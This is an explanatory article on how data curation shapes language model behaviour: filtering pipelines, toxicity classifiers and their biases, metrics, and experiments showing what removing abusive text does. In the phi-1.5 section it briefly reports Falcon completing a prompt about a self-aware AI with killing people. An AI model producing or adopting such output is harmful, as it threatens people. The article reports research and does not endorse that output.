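# Data curation and language model behaviour: what removing profanity, misinformation or fiction from training text can and cannot do

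## What data curation is and why it might change how a model behaves

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given everything before it. Developers train it on a very large amount of text, most of it from the web. Data curation is the deliberate selection and editing of this text. Developers may remove, repeat, thin out, label or rewrite text, or add text written for the purpose. They curate mostly to make the model more capable, but they also hope to make it behave better, for example by swearing less, repeating fewer falsehoods, or not adopting the conduct of fictional characters as its own.

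### Training as imitation

The body of text is the corpus. Before training, software cuts it into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that the token that really comes next gets a higher probability. For a text with tokens x₁ to x_T, the quantity to minimise is

L = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

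Suppose each word in "Please shut the door" is one token, and the model gives the four words probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.5 and 0.4, each based on the words before it. With natural logarithms, the loss is 4.61 + 3.91 + 0.69 + 0.92 = 10.13. If training raises the probability of "door" from 0.4 to 0.8, the loss falls to 9.43. The loss depends only on the probabilities the model assigns to the words in the text, and the formula has no term for truth, manners or the writer's purpose.

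The simple argument for curation is that models imitate their training text, so cleaner text should produce a cleaner model. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) opens with the observation that models learn "to imitate internet text", including falsehoods and offensive comments. For example, if "shut the" occurs 100 times in a corpus, followed 60 times by "door", 30 times by "hell" and 10 times by "window", the loss is lowest when the model gives those words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Removing the 30 rude sentences changes the best achievable prediction to 0.86 for "door", 0.14 for "window" and 0 for "hell".

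Unlike a lookup table, a neural network generalises from one context to others, so a corpus without "shut the hell up" may still teach the phrase through "what the hell" and "shut up". The curator also has to be able to find the unwanted text, and that text may have been useful for something else. Korbak and colleagues object that plain filtering reduces the supply of good text, which is already scarce, and makes the remainder less diverse, which can make a model less robust. They still want to intervene early, because large models are quite resistant to forgetting what they learned in training.

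### The stages of training, and what a curator can do at each

Training happens in several stages of very different sizes. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents them unusually fully, because the Allen Institute for AI released the data and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models along with the finished ones. The first stage, pretraining, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining followed, on 100 billion tokens of selected, higher-quality text (under 2% of the pretraining amount), and then a further 50 or 100 billion tokens taught the model to handle long documents. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Given a question, it may well write an answer, or it may write four more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

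Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Olmo 3 was first fine-tuned on example conversations, then trained on pairs of better and worse answers (preference tuning), and then trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes those that earn high rewards more likely. For the larger model, post-training took about 9 days, compared with 47 for the earlier stages. The boundary between midtraining and post-training is not sharp, because the midtraining mix already included instruction examples and worked reasoning.

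A curator can perform five operations. We can compare them by treating the total training loss as a sum over documents, each with a weight of 1.

Removing a document sets its weight to 0. In the version that Korbak and colleagues tested, a classifier scores every sentence, and the developer discards any document whose average score falls below a threshold. The developer then trains on the remaining documents, repeating them until the token budget runs out. Under a fixed budget, removing one kind of text therefore also means training more on every other kind.

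Reweighting uses weights between 0 and 1, or above 1. One of their formulas multiplies a sentence's contribution by exp(R/β), where R is minus the sentence's toxicity score and β controls how strongly toxicity reduces the weight. With β at 0.5, a sentence that scores 0.9 for toxicity has about a sixth of the influence of a sentence that scores 0. Developers of large models more often reweight by upsampling, or showing the model the same text several times. Ettinger and colleagues give an example in which they drop the bottom 40% of web text by quality and show the model the top 5% seven times.

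Labelling keeps a document's weight the same but puts a marker in front of its text. In conditional training, the best-known form of labelling, markers separate wanted from unwanted text, and the model later generates its output for users after the "wanted" marker. Rewriting replaces the document. For midtraining, the Olmo team turned Reddit material into 5.9 billion tokens of question-and-answer flashcards, and *Recycling the Web* (2025) cites similar large-scale rewriting of mathematics and code. Redaction is a mild form of rewriting. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes scrubbing sensitive personal information from the whole pretraining corpus. Adding introduces new documents, often generated by another model.

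All five methods are possible at any stage, but the amount of text at each stage affects which ones developers use. Removal and reweighting dominate pretraining, where there is too much text for people to read and developers rely on automatic scores that take little compute. Rewriting and adding text become practical in midtraining, where a few billion tokens make up a noticeable share of the total. In post-training, developers can shape individual examples. *Command A* (2025), a report on a model from Cohere, describes using a language model to reword safety examples so that the preferred answers fit the refusal policy, which includes not apologising for a refusal.

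Two things in these reports complicate any claim about behaviour. First, the curation often had some other aim. The Olmo team chose its mix of topics by training many tiny models on different mixes and predicting which mix would do best on a set of test tasks. The resulting mix strongly favours science and software, and any effect on the model's manners was a side effect. Second, developers rarely stop at curation. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes removing sexual content from the pretraining data, then merging the behaviour of a separately trained "safety and alignment teacher" into the final model. If the finished assistant is polite, the pretraining filter may have contributed little to that. Base models are therefore better for studying the effect of pretraining data, though most people only use the assistant.

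### Profanity, misinformation and fiction are different kinds of thing

The sentence "The Moon is made of bloody cheese" contains a mild British swear word, is false, and could come from a children's story. Each of these is a possible reason to remove it from training text, and each takes a different kind of evidence to establish.

A blocklist drops any document containing a listed word, so it can catch profanity without interpreting the sentence. Abuse is harder to detect, because friends swear at each other affectionately and a contemptuous remark can contain no profanity. A detector of abuse has to estimate how a reader would take the text, so developers train classifiers on human judgements instead of relying on lists alone. Even then, the wording may not be enough to identify abuse. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the meaning of a sentence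 also depends on who is speaking, to whom, and under which community's norms.

Whether a claim is misinformation depends on the facts, and style alone cannot reveal that. A page written in 1990 that places the world's tallest building in Chicago was correct then but is wrong now. A fact-checker's article also contains false claims, because it quotes what it refutes. A detector therefore needs information from outside the text, such as a reference work, a date, or a judgement about the publisher. Judging by publisher is a proxy, and it will misclassify true articles on unreliable sites and false ones on reliable sites.

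Whether a text is fiction depends on the writer's intention. The sentence "I poisoned the well" could appear in a novel or a confession, but the novelist is not lying, because readers aren't meant to believe it. The best evidence that a text is fiction is usually information about where it came from, such as a library catalogue entry, a publisher's category or its presence in an archive of fan stories. Without that information, a classifier can look for features of narrative prose, but it may mistake memoirs and magazine journalism for fiction because they share those features.

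Profanity, misinformation and fiction also overlap in training text. Novels contain a lot of swearing and many sentences that are literally false, so a filter for one target will remove some of another. If a model tells stories differently after researchers filter profanity from its training text, the cause may be that the filter also removed fiction.

### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

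"Does the filtered model behave better?" can refer to at least three measurements, and they need not move together.

One is unprompted output, where the experimenter gives the model only a start-of-text marker and samples what it writes. Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 samples from each model this way and averaged their scores. This method comes closest to measuring what the model learned as typical text.

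Provoked output is what a model writes in response to a prompt that is likely to elicit unwanted text. The prompt may do this by accident, as half a sentence from an ordinary web page can, or it may come from an adversary. Korbak and colleagues also ran repeated rounds of an automated search for prompts that elicit offensive text, and measured how quickly each model's scores worsened. A model can do well on the first measurement, which can miss rare behaviour, and badly on this one. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) found this in *REALTOXICITYPROMPTS* with a model set to generate in the style of Wikipedia.

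To test the third outcome, toxicity identification, an experimenter shows the model a comment written by someone else and checks whether it can tell that the comment is abusive. A content moderator needs this ability, and so does an assistant that has to notice when a user is quoting a threat. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), reports evidence that toxicity filtering weakens this ability while lowering toxic generation, the rate at which a model's own output gets a high toxicity score. Similarly, volunteering a myth, agreeing with a user who believes it, and recognising it as a myth are separate behaviours.

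### How researchers measure toxicity

Most of the numbers on abusive language come from the Perspective API, a free online classifier that the Google subsidiary Jigsaw has run since 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The classifier returns a toxicity score from 0 to 1, with separate scores for profanity, insult, threat, identity attack and other attributes. Researchers commonly count a text as toxic when its toxicity score passes 0.5.

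Researchers disagree about what the score means. Gehman and colleagues treat it as the probability that a text is toxic, citing the way Jigsaw calibrated the model. Hartmann and colleagues argue that it corresponds neither to severity nor to how many people would object, because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set that was half toxic and half not, which no real corpus resembles. On either reading, a text that scores 0.9 is not necessarily three times as offensive as one that scores 0.3. Human judgements offer some support for the scores. In *REALTOXICITYPROMPTS*, three of the researchers judged 100 web documents themselves and agreed with the tool 88% of the time. For 100 pieces of model output, agreement was 80%, so the tool was somewhat less reliable on the kind of text that researchers use it to grade.

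RealToxicityPrompts, the dataset in that paper, consists of about 100,000 sentences from web pages, each cut in half. The first half serves as a prompt, and the model generates 25 continuations. Two measures summarise their toxicity scores. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations of each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more. Some later work adds the toxic fraction, the share of all continuations that count as toxic.

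Here is a miniature version with two prompts and five continuations each:

| | Scores of the five continuations | Worst score | Any at 0.5 or above? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.05, 0.10, 0.08, 0.62, 0.12 | 0.62 | yes |
| Prompt B | 0.03, 0.20, 0.41, 0.07, 0.15 | 0.41 | no |

The expected maximum toxicity is (0.62 + 0.41) / 2, or about 0.52. The toxicity probability is 1 out of 2, or 0.5. The toxic fraction is 1 out of 10, or 0.1.

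The same set of outputs from one model can give a headline figure of either 50% or 10%, depending on the measure. The gap widens with more samples. If every continuation had an independent 3% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one in 25 would be 1 − 0.97²⁵, or about 53%. So a toxicity probability near one half does not mean that the model is abusive half the time. Such worst-case measures are useful to a developer whose product will generate millions of replies, but they are misleading as a description of a typical reply.

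Comparing figures across papers is even riskier. Korbak and colleagues used a different classifier, Detoxify, and reported an average instead of a maximum. They also evaluated their models with the same classifier that had scored the training data, as many others have done with Perspective. Any kind of abuse that the classifier misses then goes undetected in both the training data and the evaluation.

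Perspective has also changed over time. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts prompts in February 2023 and found 11,676 toxic ones, compared with 21,744 in the published dataset, because Jigsaw had retrained the classifier. The expected maximum toxicity for one method of making models less toxic fell from 33.2% to 23.6% on unchanged output, a bigger improvement than some methods achieve by design. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring old outputs before comparing them with new ones, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service will end on December 31, 2026. Hartmann and colleagues have released scores for 5.9 million text snippets as a fixed reference, but output from new models will have to be scored with another tool.

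## How filters choose what to remove, and what they remove by mistake

Developers choose training text with much the same tools that researchers use to grade a model's output, but on a far larger scale. They usually start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose regular snapshots each hold terabytes of text. No team could read even one snapshot, so developers run the pages through a series of automatic tests, usually starting with those that need the least computation, and keep the pages that pass them all.

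### The steps of a pipeline

The filter that needs the least computation checks only a page's web address. The developer takes a blocklist of sites, such as the public UT1 list, and discards every page from those sites. Pages are not scored, so there is no threshold to set. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) report in *Toxicity of the Commons* that developers used this method for the open web corpus FineWeb and the training data for Meta's Llama 3. They think it may work well against pornography, but it does not remove an abusive comment thread on an ordinary news site.

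A word-list filter checks the text itself and removes a page when the listed words reach a set number, often just one, or a set proportion of the text. The filter for ROOTS, the corpus for the multilingual model BLOOM, removed pages with a high ratio of words typical of pornographic spam. Using a proportion keeps long articles that mention one such word in passing.

A developer using a toxicity classifier, such as the Perspective API, has to choose a cut-off score. A cut-off of 0.8 removes only the highest-scoring passages. Lowering it to 0.4 removes more abuse, but also more harmless text.

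A quality filter is also a classifier. The developer trains it to distinguish text worth imitating, typically Wikipedia or books, from random web text, then drops pages that score below a chosen threshold. Because the training examples aren't labelled for harm, any effect the filter has on abuse or falsehood is indirect.

The test that takes the most computation uses a language model as a judge. The developer writes instructions, for example to label a page as harmful only if it promotes the harm it describes, and the model returns a label or score for each page. This is too slow for a whole corpus. Arnett and colleagues needed 205 minutes on one Nvidia H100 chip to label 100,000 passages with Llama 3.1, and 5 minutes with a small classifier trained to copy Llama's labels. At those rates, a billion passages would take the chip almost four years with Llama and about five weeks with the small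 classifier. Developers therefore often have the judge label a sample and train a small classifier on the results. The classifier reproduces the judge's mistakes and adds some of its own.

### The C4 word list

The best-documented word list is the one used to filter C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus. Google researchers built C4 from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl and used it to train the T5 model. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) published versions of the corpus with and without the filters, so that others could see what had been removed. The pipeline keeps only lines that end in punctuation and have at least three words. It discards pages with fewer than five sentences, pages with placeholder text, and pages to which a language detector assigns less than a 99% probability of being English.

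One of C4's filters discards any page containing a word from a public file called the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words". The list was made to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, where a mistaken match removed one suggestion rather than a whole page.

Here is the rule applied to five invented sentences. "Ass" and "sex" are both on the list.

| Sentence somewhere on the page | Match | What happens to the page | Correct, if the target is abuse? |
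|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody asked you, you stupid ass." | ass | dropped | yes |
| "You saved my ass yesterday, thank you!" | ass | dropped | no |
| "Most patients can have sex again a few weeks after a heart attack." | sex | dropped | no |
| "The court ruled that two people of the same sex could marry." | sex | dropped | no |
| "With the greatest respect, people of that religion are simply less honest than we are." | none | kept | no |

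These cases are deliberately hard, so one right answer in five is not an estimate of the list's accuracy on real pages. Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 pages that the list had removed and grouped them by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Sixteen clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other clusters dealt with science, medicine, law and politics. Some of those pages may have been abusive in other ways, but most of what the list removed was not mainly pornography.

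The list also disproportionately removes long pages. It cut C4 from 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens to 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens, removing under 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that stayed.

Some mistaken removals follow from the one-match rule alone, because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word. If a listed word appears by chance once in every 10,000 words, a page of n words is kept with probability (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which is 96% for a page of 400 words and 61% for one of 5,000. A 100,000-word novel posted on a single page would have a chance of about 1 in 22,000, so a developer who uses this rule to remove profanity will also remove long fiction.

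### Whose text disappears

Dodge and colleagues also checked whether the list removed text about some groups of people more than others. They searched for 22 kinds of identity mention, covering gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and measured how strongly each was associated with removal. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had the strongest association. They then read a sample of 50 removed pages and judged that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. In this small sample, most of the pages were offensive or sexual, but the list also removed ordinary discussion that a developer would want to keep.

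A statistical model assigned each page to the variety of English it most resembled. Earlier researchers had trained the model on 60 million tweets with known locations, combined with US census data. The word list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English and 7.2% of those in the remaining category.

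A model trained on tweets may mislabel web pages, for instance by treating slang from anywhere as African American English. *Data Caricatures* (2025), a later study of African American text in 12 open corpora, adds human judgements to such automatic labels. African American English was already rare in C4 before the word list removed 42% of it. The filtered corpus has roughly 255,000 pages in African American English, or 0.07% of the total, which implies about 440,000 pages, or 0.11%, before the list was applied.

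Quality filters have a different bias, towards text that resembles a particular kind of writing. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3. It is a logistic regression, which adds up weights for words and short phrases and turns the sum into a probability. It was trained to separate books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit from random Common Crawl pages, and the rebuilt version did so correctly about 92% of the time.

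They then scored 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers, because a school's location is a good guide to the community its writers come from. Compared with a piece about food, an opinion piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher on a scale of 0 to 100, and a piece about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9.

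The effects of wealth, education and location were smaller. Scores rose by one point with each doubling of local home values, each rise of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with degrees, or each rise of 14 percentage points in the urban share of the population. But these differences tend to occur together. A hypothetical school might be in a wholly rural county where 20% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. Another of the same size might be in a wholly urban county where the figures are 70% and $800,000. Estimates from Gururangan and colleagues imply that the urban school's articles would score about 13 points higher on average. However, all the factors they measured explain only 14% of the variation between schools, and student journalism is an unusual kind of text.

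Gururangan and colleagues used the filter to score 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated as unreliable, and found no significant difference between the two groups' scores. This result gives developers no reason to expect that text the filter rates as "high quality" will also be true. The scores did not track literary prizes either, since Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

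### Seven filters on the same pages

The losses depend heavily on which filter a developer picks. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and sorted the filtering methods into eight strategies, some of them hard to replicate, such as human review and unpublished safety policies. They then tested seven filters on five samples of about 103,000 English web pages each. To see who was affected, they identified people named in the text and looked up their gender and origin, mainly in the public database Wikidata. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans.

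Percentage of mentions removed:

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API, cut-off 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| fastText hate-speech classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check classifier, cut-off 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
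| Quality filter modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Quality filter modelled on pages popular on Reddit | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The test applied the word lists sentence by sentence, so C4's whole-page rule would remove more than the first row suggests. Under each of the five filters aimed at harm, a group of women loses the most, though the gap is negligible for Perspective. Pornography partly explains this, since the most common occupation among the Western women in the removed sentences was pornographic actor. Whether removing those sentences was a mistake depends on what the developer wanted to remove. Other matches look like errors. "Dick" was among the five most frequent hits from the C4 list, and since every sentence in the test named a person, some of those hits were presumably men called Dick.

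The classifiers also differed in what they flagged as abuse. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and the fastText classifier 2,649. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that the fastText classifier flagged. Two corpora described as filtered for toxic content can therefore be quite different.

The quality filters removed far more text, but they removed harmful sentences at a lower rate than the rest. The filter modelled on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and about 90% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful. For the filter modelled on Reddit links, the figures were 55% and 69%. Both filters therefore raised the share of flagged sentences in the remaining text, the second by about a quarter. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that quality is not a proxy for safety.

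### Sorting harmful text by intent

A page of advice for heart patients may share a word with a pornographic page, even though their purposes differ. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter meant to separate pages by purpose. It sorts them into safe, topical and toxic across five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm (including misinformation), sexual content, illegal activity and self-harm. For example, a history of riots is topical, while a page urging people to riot is toxic. The developer can then remove the toxic pages and keep the topical ones.

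They wrote a prompt with these definitions for OpenAI's GPT-4o and tested it on 491 web pages that two specialists had labelled. The prompt reached 87% precision (the share of flagged pages that are toxic) and 79% recall (the share of toxic pages that the filter flags). Perspective, which they ran on short chunks of each page, reached 80% precision and 51% recall, so it missed about half of the toxic pages. Precision would be lower on the open web, where toxic pages are much rarer than in the test set.

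The prompt worked best on sexual content (89% and 87%) and less well on hate and violence (73% and 61%), where news reports of hateful statements caused many of the errors. Its performance also depended on using the model it was written for. With the same prompt, Google's Gemma 2 found only 23% of the toxic pages.

Since GPT-4o is too expensive to run on a whole corpus, Mendu and colleagues trained a smaller classifier, HarmFormer, on 253,000 pages that GPT-4o had labelled using the prompt. HarmFormer reached 88% precision and 81% recall on held-out pages, but GPT-4o had labelled those too, so the figures measure agreement with GPT-4o, not with people. On a separate set of short texts that OpenAI had released for testing moderation tools, recall was 84% but precision fell to 64%, meaning that more than a third of the texts HarmFormer flagged were not toxic according to the set's labels.

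The prompt can also be used for a rough check of the C4 rules. Mendu and colleagues ran it on a million pages each from Common Crawl and C4, and it labelled 4.1% of the Common Crawl pages and 2.1% of the C4 pages as toxic. Most of the difference is sexual content, which made up 2.2% of Common Crawl and 0.5% of C4. Hate and violence made up 0.2% of Common Crawl and 0.3% of C4. Other C4 filters may have contributed, and the prompt misses a lot of hate, but these results, like the invented sentences above, suggest that a list of rude words helps remove pornography but does little about contempt in polite language.

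Arnett and colleagues worked with a corpus of out-of-copyright books and newspapers, mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries. A toxicity classifier trained on modern web text gave high scores to passages with many capital letters and was too sensitive to words like "army". Word lists would do no better, since "bitch" in one set of old newspapers always meant a female animal. The team therefore trained an open classifier, Celadon, which scores each passage from 0 to 3 on five scales: race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, disability, and violence.

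Celadon's plain accuracy ranges from 80% to 98.5%, but the top figure means little. About 98% of the training passages score 0 on the disability scale, so a program that always gave 0 would do nearly as well. Weighted accuracy, which allows for the rarity of higher scores, is between 70% and 75%. The labels came from a language model, Llama 3.1. Arnett and colleagues had checked the instructions for that model against their own labels for just 15 passages.

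The thresholds are deliberately lenient, to keep scarce public-domain text and preserve its historical character. A passage counts as clean if its five scores add up to 3 or less and none of them is a 3. A total of 4 to 6, or a single 3 on its own, counts as mild. Only passages with a total of 7 or more go to a language model for closer treatment. The polite sentence about a dishonest religion would probably get a 2 for religion, the score for text that is openly biased but not aggressive. With 0 on the other scales, it would pass untouched, as it does under C4's rule.

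### What developers do now

*Beam Model Technical Report* describes the model's web pipeline in unusual detail for a recent model report. The developer, Reflection, started with 245 billion web pages and separated mathematics, code and science from the rest before filtering. The remaining English text came to 101 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates left 47 trillion, simple rules about features such as page length left 15 trillion, and a quality classifier left 6.7 trillion, about one-fifteenth of the English text before filtering.

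The team chose the rules by a measure of efficiency. A language model acting as judge scored sample pages from 0 to 4, and for each candidate rule the team calculated

efficiency = (average score of the kept text − average score before filtering) / share of text removed

If a rule removes 20% of the text and the average rises from 2.0 to 2.3, its efficiency is 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5. Removing pages at random has an expected efficiency of 0. The team also looked at what each leading rule would remove before adopting it. A developer might notice an error like C4's removal of medical pages this way.

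Separating the technical text first mattered. The Reflection team found that a widely used set of rules from earlier pipelines would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in each of its finished collections of mathematics, code and science pages. Technical writing has odd punctuation and long strings of symbols, so rules designed for ordinary prose can easily remove it as junk.

To build the quality classifier, the team had a judge model label several hundred thousand pages and trained a small classifier on them. They tested it on a hand-picked set of awkward cases, such as well-written pages on taboo subjects. Given one good and one bad page from this set, the classifier ranked the good one higher 91% of the time, compared with 65% for DCLM and 52% for FineWeb-Edu, two popular open classifiers. Random guessing would score 50%. The main test was how much computing the resulting text saved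 in training. The team selected its classifier for capability, and these figures don't measure whether the resulting model is more polite.

The report's account of removing sexual content and personal data is much shorter. It mentions plans for filters aimed at individual harms but gives no thresholds, error rates or amounts removed, so readers cannot tell how many pages about health or gay people were removed along with the pornography. Stranisci and Hardmeier found the same lack of detail across the field. They list ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, whose reports do not mention a strategy for filtering harmful text. They single out the developers of Dolma, the open corpus behind the first Olmo model, for checking how their toxicity classifier treats different dialects of English.

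## Whether removing profanity and abuse makes a model polite

Models trained on text that contains less abuse produce less abuse. Researchers found this repeatedly between 2020 and 2023, even when their filters misjudged much of the text they removed. But filtered models still produce toxic text far more often after a hostile prompt than after a harmless prompt, and a low toxicity score is weak evidence that a model is polite. Today's assistants are probably polite mostly because of post-training.

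### Early experiments with cleaner text

In 2020, Gehman and colleagues compared models trained on different corpora. GPT-1 was trained on books, GPT-2 and GPT-3 mostly on web text, and CTRL on several kinds of text labelled by source. Without any prompt, the most toxic of 100 samples had an average toxicity score above 0.5 for every model. GPT-1 reached high scores in the fewest samples, and the books it was trained on were high in toxicity. When given harmless half-sentences to complete, the models produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for between 44% and 60% of the prompts. With toxic prompts, the share rose to between 82% and 90%, so the prompt mattered more than the choice of model.

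The 44% figure is for CTRL in its Wikipedia setting. Gehman and colleagues describe this model as trained only on Wikipedia, and later work has repeated that description, but their method section shows that they used the ordinary CTRL model with a "Wikipedia" marker in front of the prompt. The figure is therefore not evidence about a model that has never seen abuse.

RealToxicityPrompts also includes a more direct test, in which GPT-2 was trained further on about 150,000 web documents. The toxicity probability on harmless prompts fell from 48% to 23% when the documents were non-toxic and rose to 77% when they were toxic. Blocking GPT-2 from generating any word on the list used for C4 lowered the probability only from 48% to 43%, so a model that cannot use the listed swear words can still write nearly as much text that Perspective scores as toxic.

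GPT-2 had already learned from abusive text before this extra training. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) instead trained models with 1.4 billion weights from scratch, one on C4 and three on versions of C4 that excluded documents scoring above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 for toxicity. These versions kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents, respectively. The table gives the toxicity probability in percent for both sets of experiments.

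| Model | No prompt | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 33 | 48 | 88 |
| GPT-2, trained further on non-toxic text | 9 | 23 | 59 |
| C4 model | 16 | 44 | 87 |
| C4 model, cut-off 0.2 | 9 | 28 | 63 |
| C4 model, cut-off 0.1 | 11 | 20 | 56 |
| C4 model, cut-off 0.05 | 4 | 17 | 41 |
| C4 model, output filter only | 1 | 5 | 31 |

About 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training data were toxic, compared with 0.6% in C4, which had been filtered with the word list. The model trained on C4 wrote toxic text half as often as GPT-2 without a prompt, but did hardly any better with one. This comparison is rough, because the two models differ in size and design and the teams scored their output at different times.

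The comparison among the C4 models is cleaner, and filtering clearly worked there. If every continuation carried the same risk, a fall from 44% to 17% would mean that the toxic share of continuations fell from about 2.3% to 0.7%. But this took the strictest cut-off, which removed 78% of the documents even though only 0.6% scored 0.5 or more. Over 99% of the removed documents would therefore not normally count as toxic.

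Filtering the output lowered toxicity scores more than filtering the training text did. For each reply, Welbl and colleagues let the unfiltered C4 model write up to four continuations and kept the first that a separate classifier rated as almost certainly harmless, or the least toxic of the four if none qualified. A developer who only wants low toxicity scores would do better to start with the output filter. Combining it with the strictest training filter lowered the scores further, to 1% on harmless prompts and 8% on toxic ones.

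### What human raters found, and who paid

Welbl and colleagues had used Perspective both to filter the training text and to score the results, so they also asked people to rate the outputs. At least three annotators, from a pool of 49, rated each of 300 continuations per model. On average, they agreed that the filtered models were less toxic. But among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, they judged most of those from the heavily filtered models not toxic. Perspective's known bias is part of the reason: of the most strictly filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Once a model is fairly clean, a lower score may therefore mean that it avoids certain subjects rather than that it is more polite.

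The raters saw little change in grammar or coherence, but the filtered models were worse at predicting text. On held-out C4 documents, the strictest filter raised the loss by 7% for harmless text and by 34% for toxic text. Overall, the model trained with this filter predicted C4 about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. A toxicity detector that used the filtered model's internal representations was also slightly less accurate.

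Toxicity filtering harmed the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. Before filtering, the C4 model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised both losses, but more for the sentences about women. Among the ethnic groups compared, the loss rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. It also rose more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in White-aligned English, and was already much higher before filtering (5.53 against 4.77). C4's word list had already removed African American English at the highest rate, so the toxicity filter further reduced text that was already scarce.

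When Welbl and colleagues used these tweets as prompts, Perspective gave the strictest model a toxicity probability of 22% for African American English and 14% for White-aligned English. Human raters found no clear difference between the two, though with only 100 samples per group they could have missed a small one. The gap in Perspective's scores may therefore come largely from how it rates text rather than from what the model wrote.

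### Filtering for opinions, and replacing the web

A filter can also target hateful opinions instead of rude wording. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) wrote "trigger phrases", short statements of the views they wanted to remove, such as a white supremacist slogan. They added each phrase after the opening of every document and used a language model to compute p(t | d), the probability of the phrase t given the document d. A racist slogan is much more likely to follow a racist tirade than a cake recipe. They removed documents that made any phrase too likely, which shrank the corpus by 3.7%.

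Eleven colleagues then read samples and judged 9.43% of the documents marked for removal to be harmful, compared with 0.66% of those marked to be kept. The method is good at finding concentrations of harmful text, but 83% of the documents it marked for removal were harmless, and 6% explained or opposed hateful views. If these rates held across the corpus, the filter would have removed about a third of the harmful documents. Phrases about politics worked better than phrases about sexism or homophobia.

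Even so, models with 355 million weights trained on the filtered corpus had lower maximum toxicity than models trained on unfiltered text or on text filtered with a word list alone. They also did better than the word-list model on two standard word-prediction tests, though the unfiltered model did best. Ngo and colleagues got some improvement while removing only a small part of the corpus, much less than Welbl and colleagues had to remove.

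The most favourable case comes from a model trained on almost no web text. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (Li, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) describes phi-1.5, a Microsoft Research model with 1.3 billion weights. It was trained on about 30 billion tokens. Of these, 6 billion were computer code, and language models wrote the rest in the style of a textbook. The researchers wrote 86 prompts meant to provoke offensive output and graded the replies by hand. Phi-1.5, which had no post-training, failed on 34 prompts, compared with 54 for Llama 2 7B and 50 for Falcon 7B. Llama and Falcon also each misunderstood more than a dozen. When asked to complete a sentence about what an AI would do first after becoming self-aware, Falcon wrote about killing people, while phi-1.5 wrote about trying to understand their motives.

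Even with almost no web text, a failure rate of 40% is high, and Li and colleagues say that the model is "not immune". The comparison is also loose, because the team wrote the prompts and graded the replies itself, and the two rival models were over five times larger. A model of the same size that Li and colleagues had trained on web text alone would have been a better control, but they do not report its results on these prompts. The textbooks also supplied billions of words of patient explanation, including material on daily life and on how other people think, which may have contributed as much to the result as the absence of abuse.

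### Why low toxicity is not politeness

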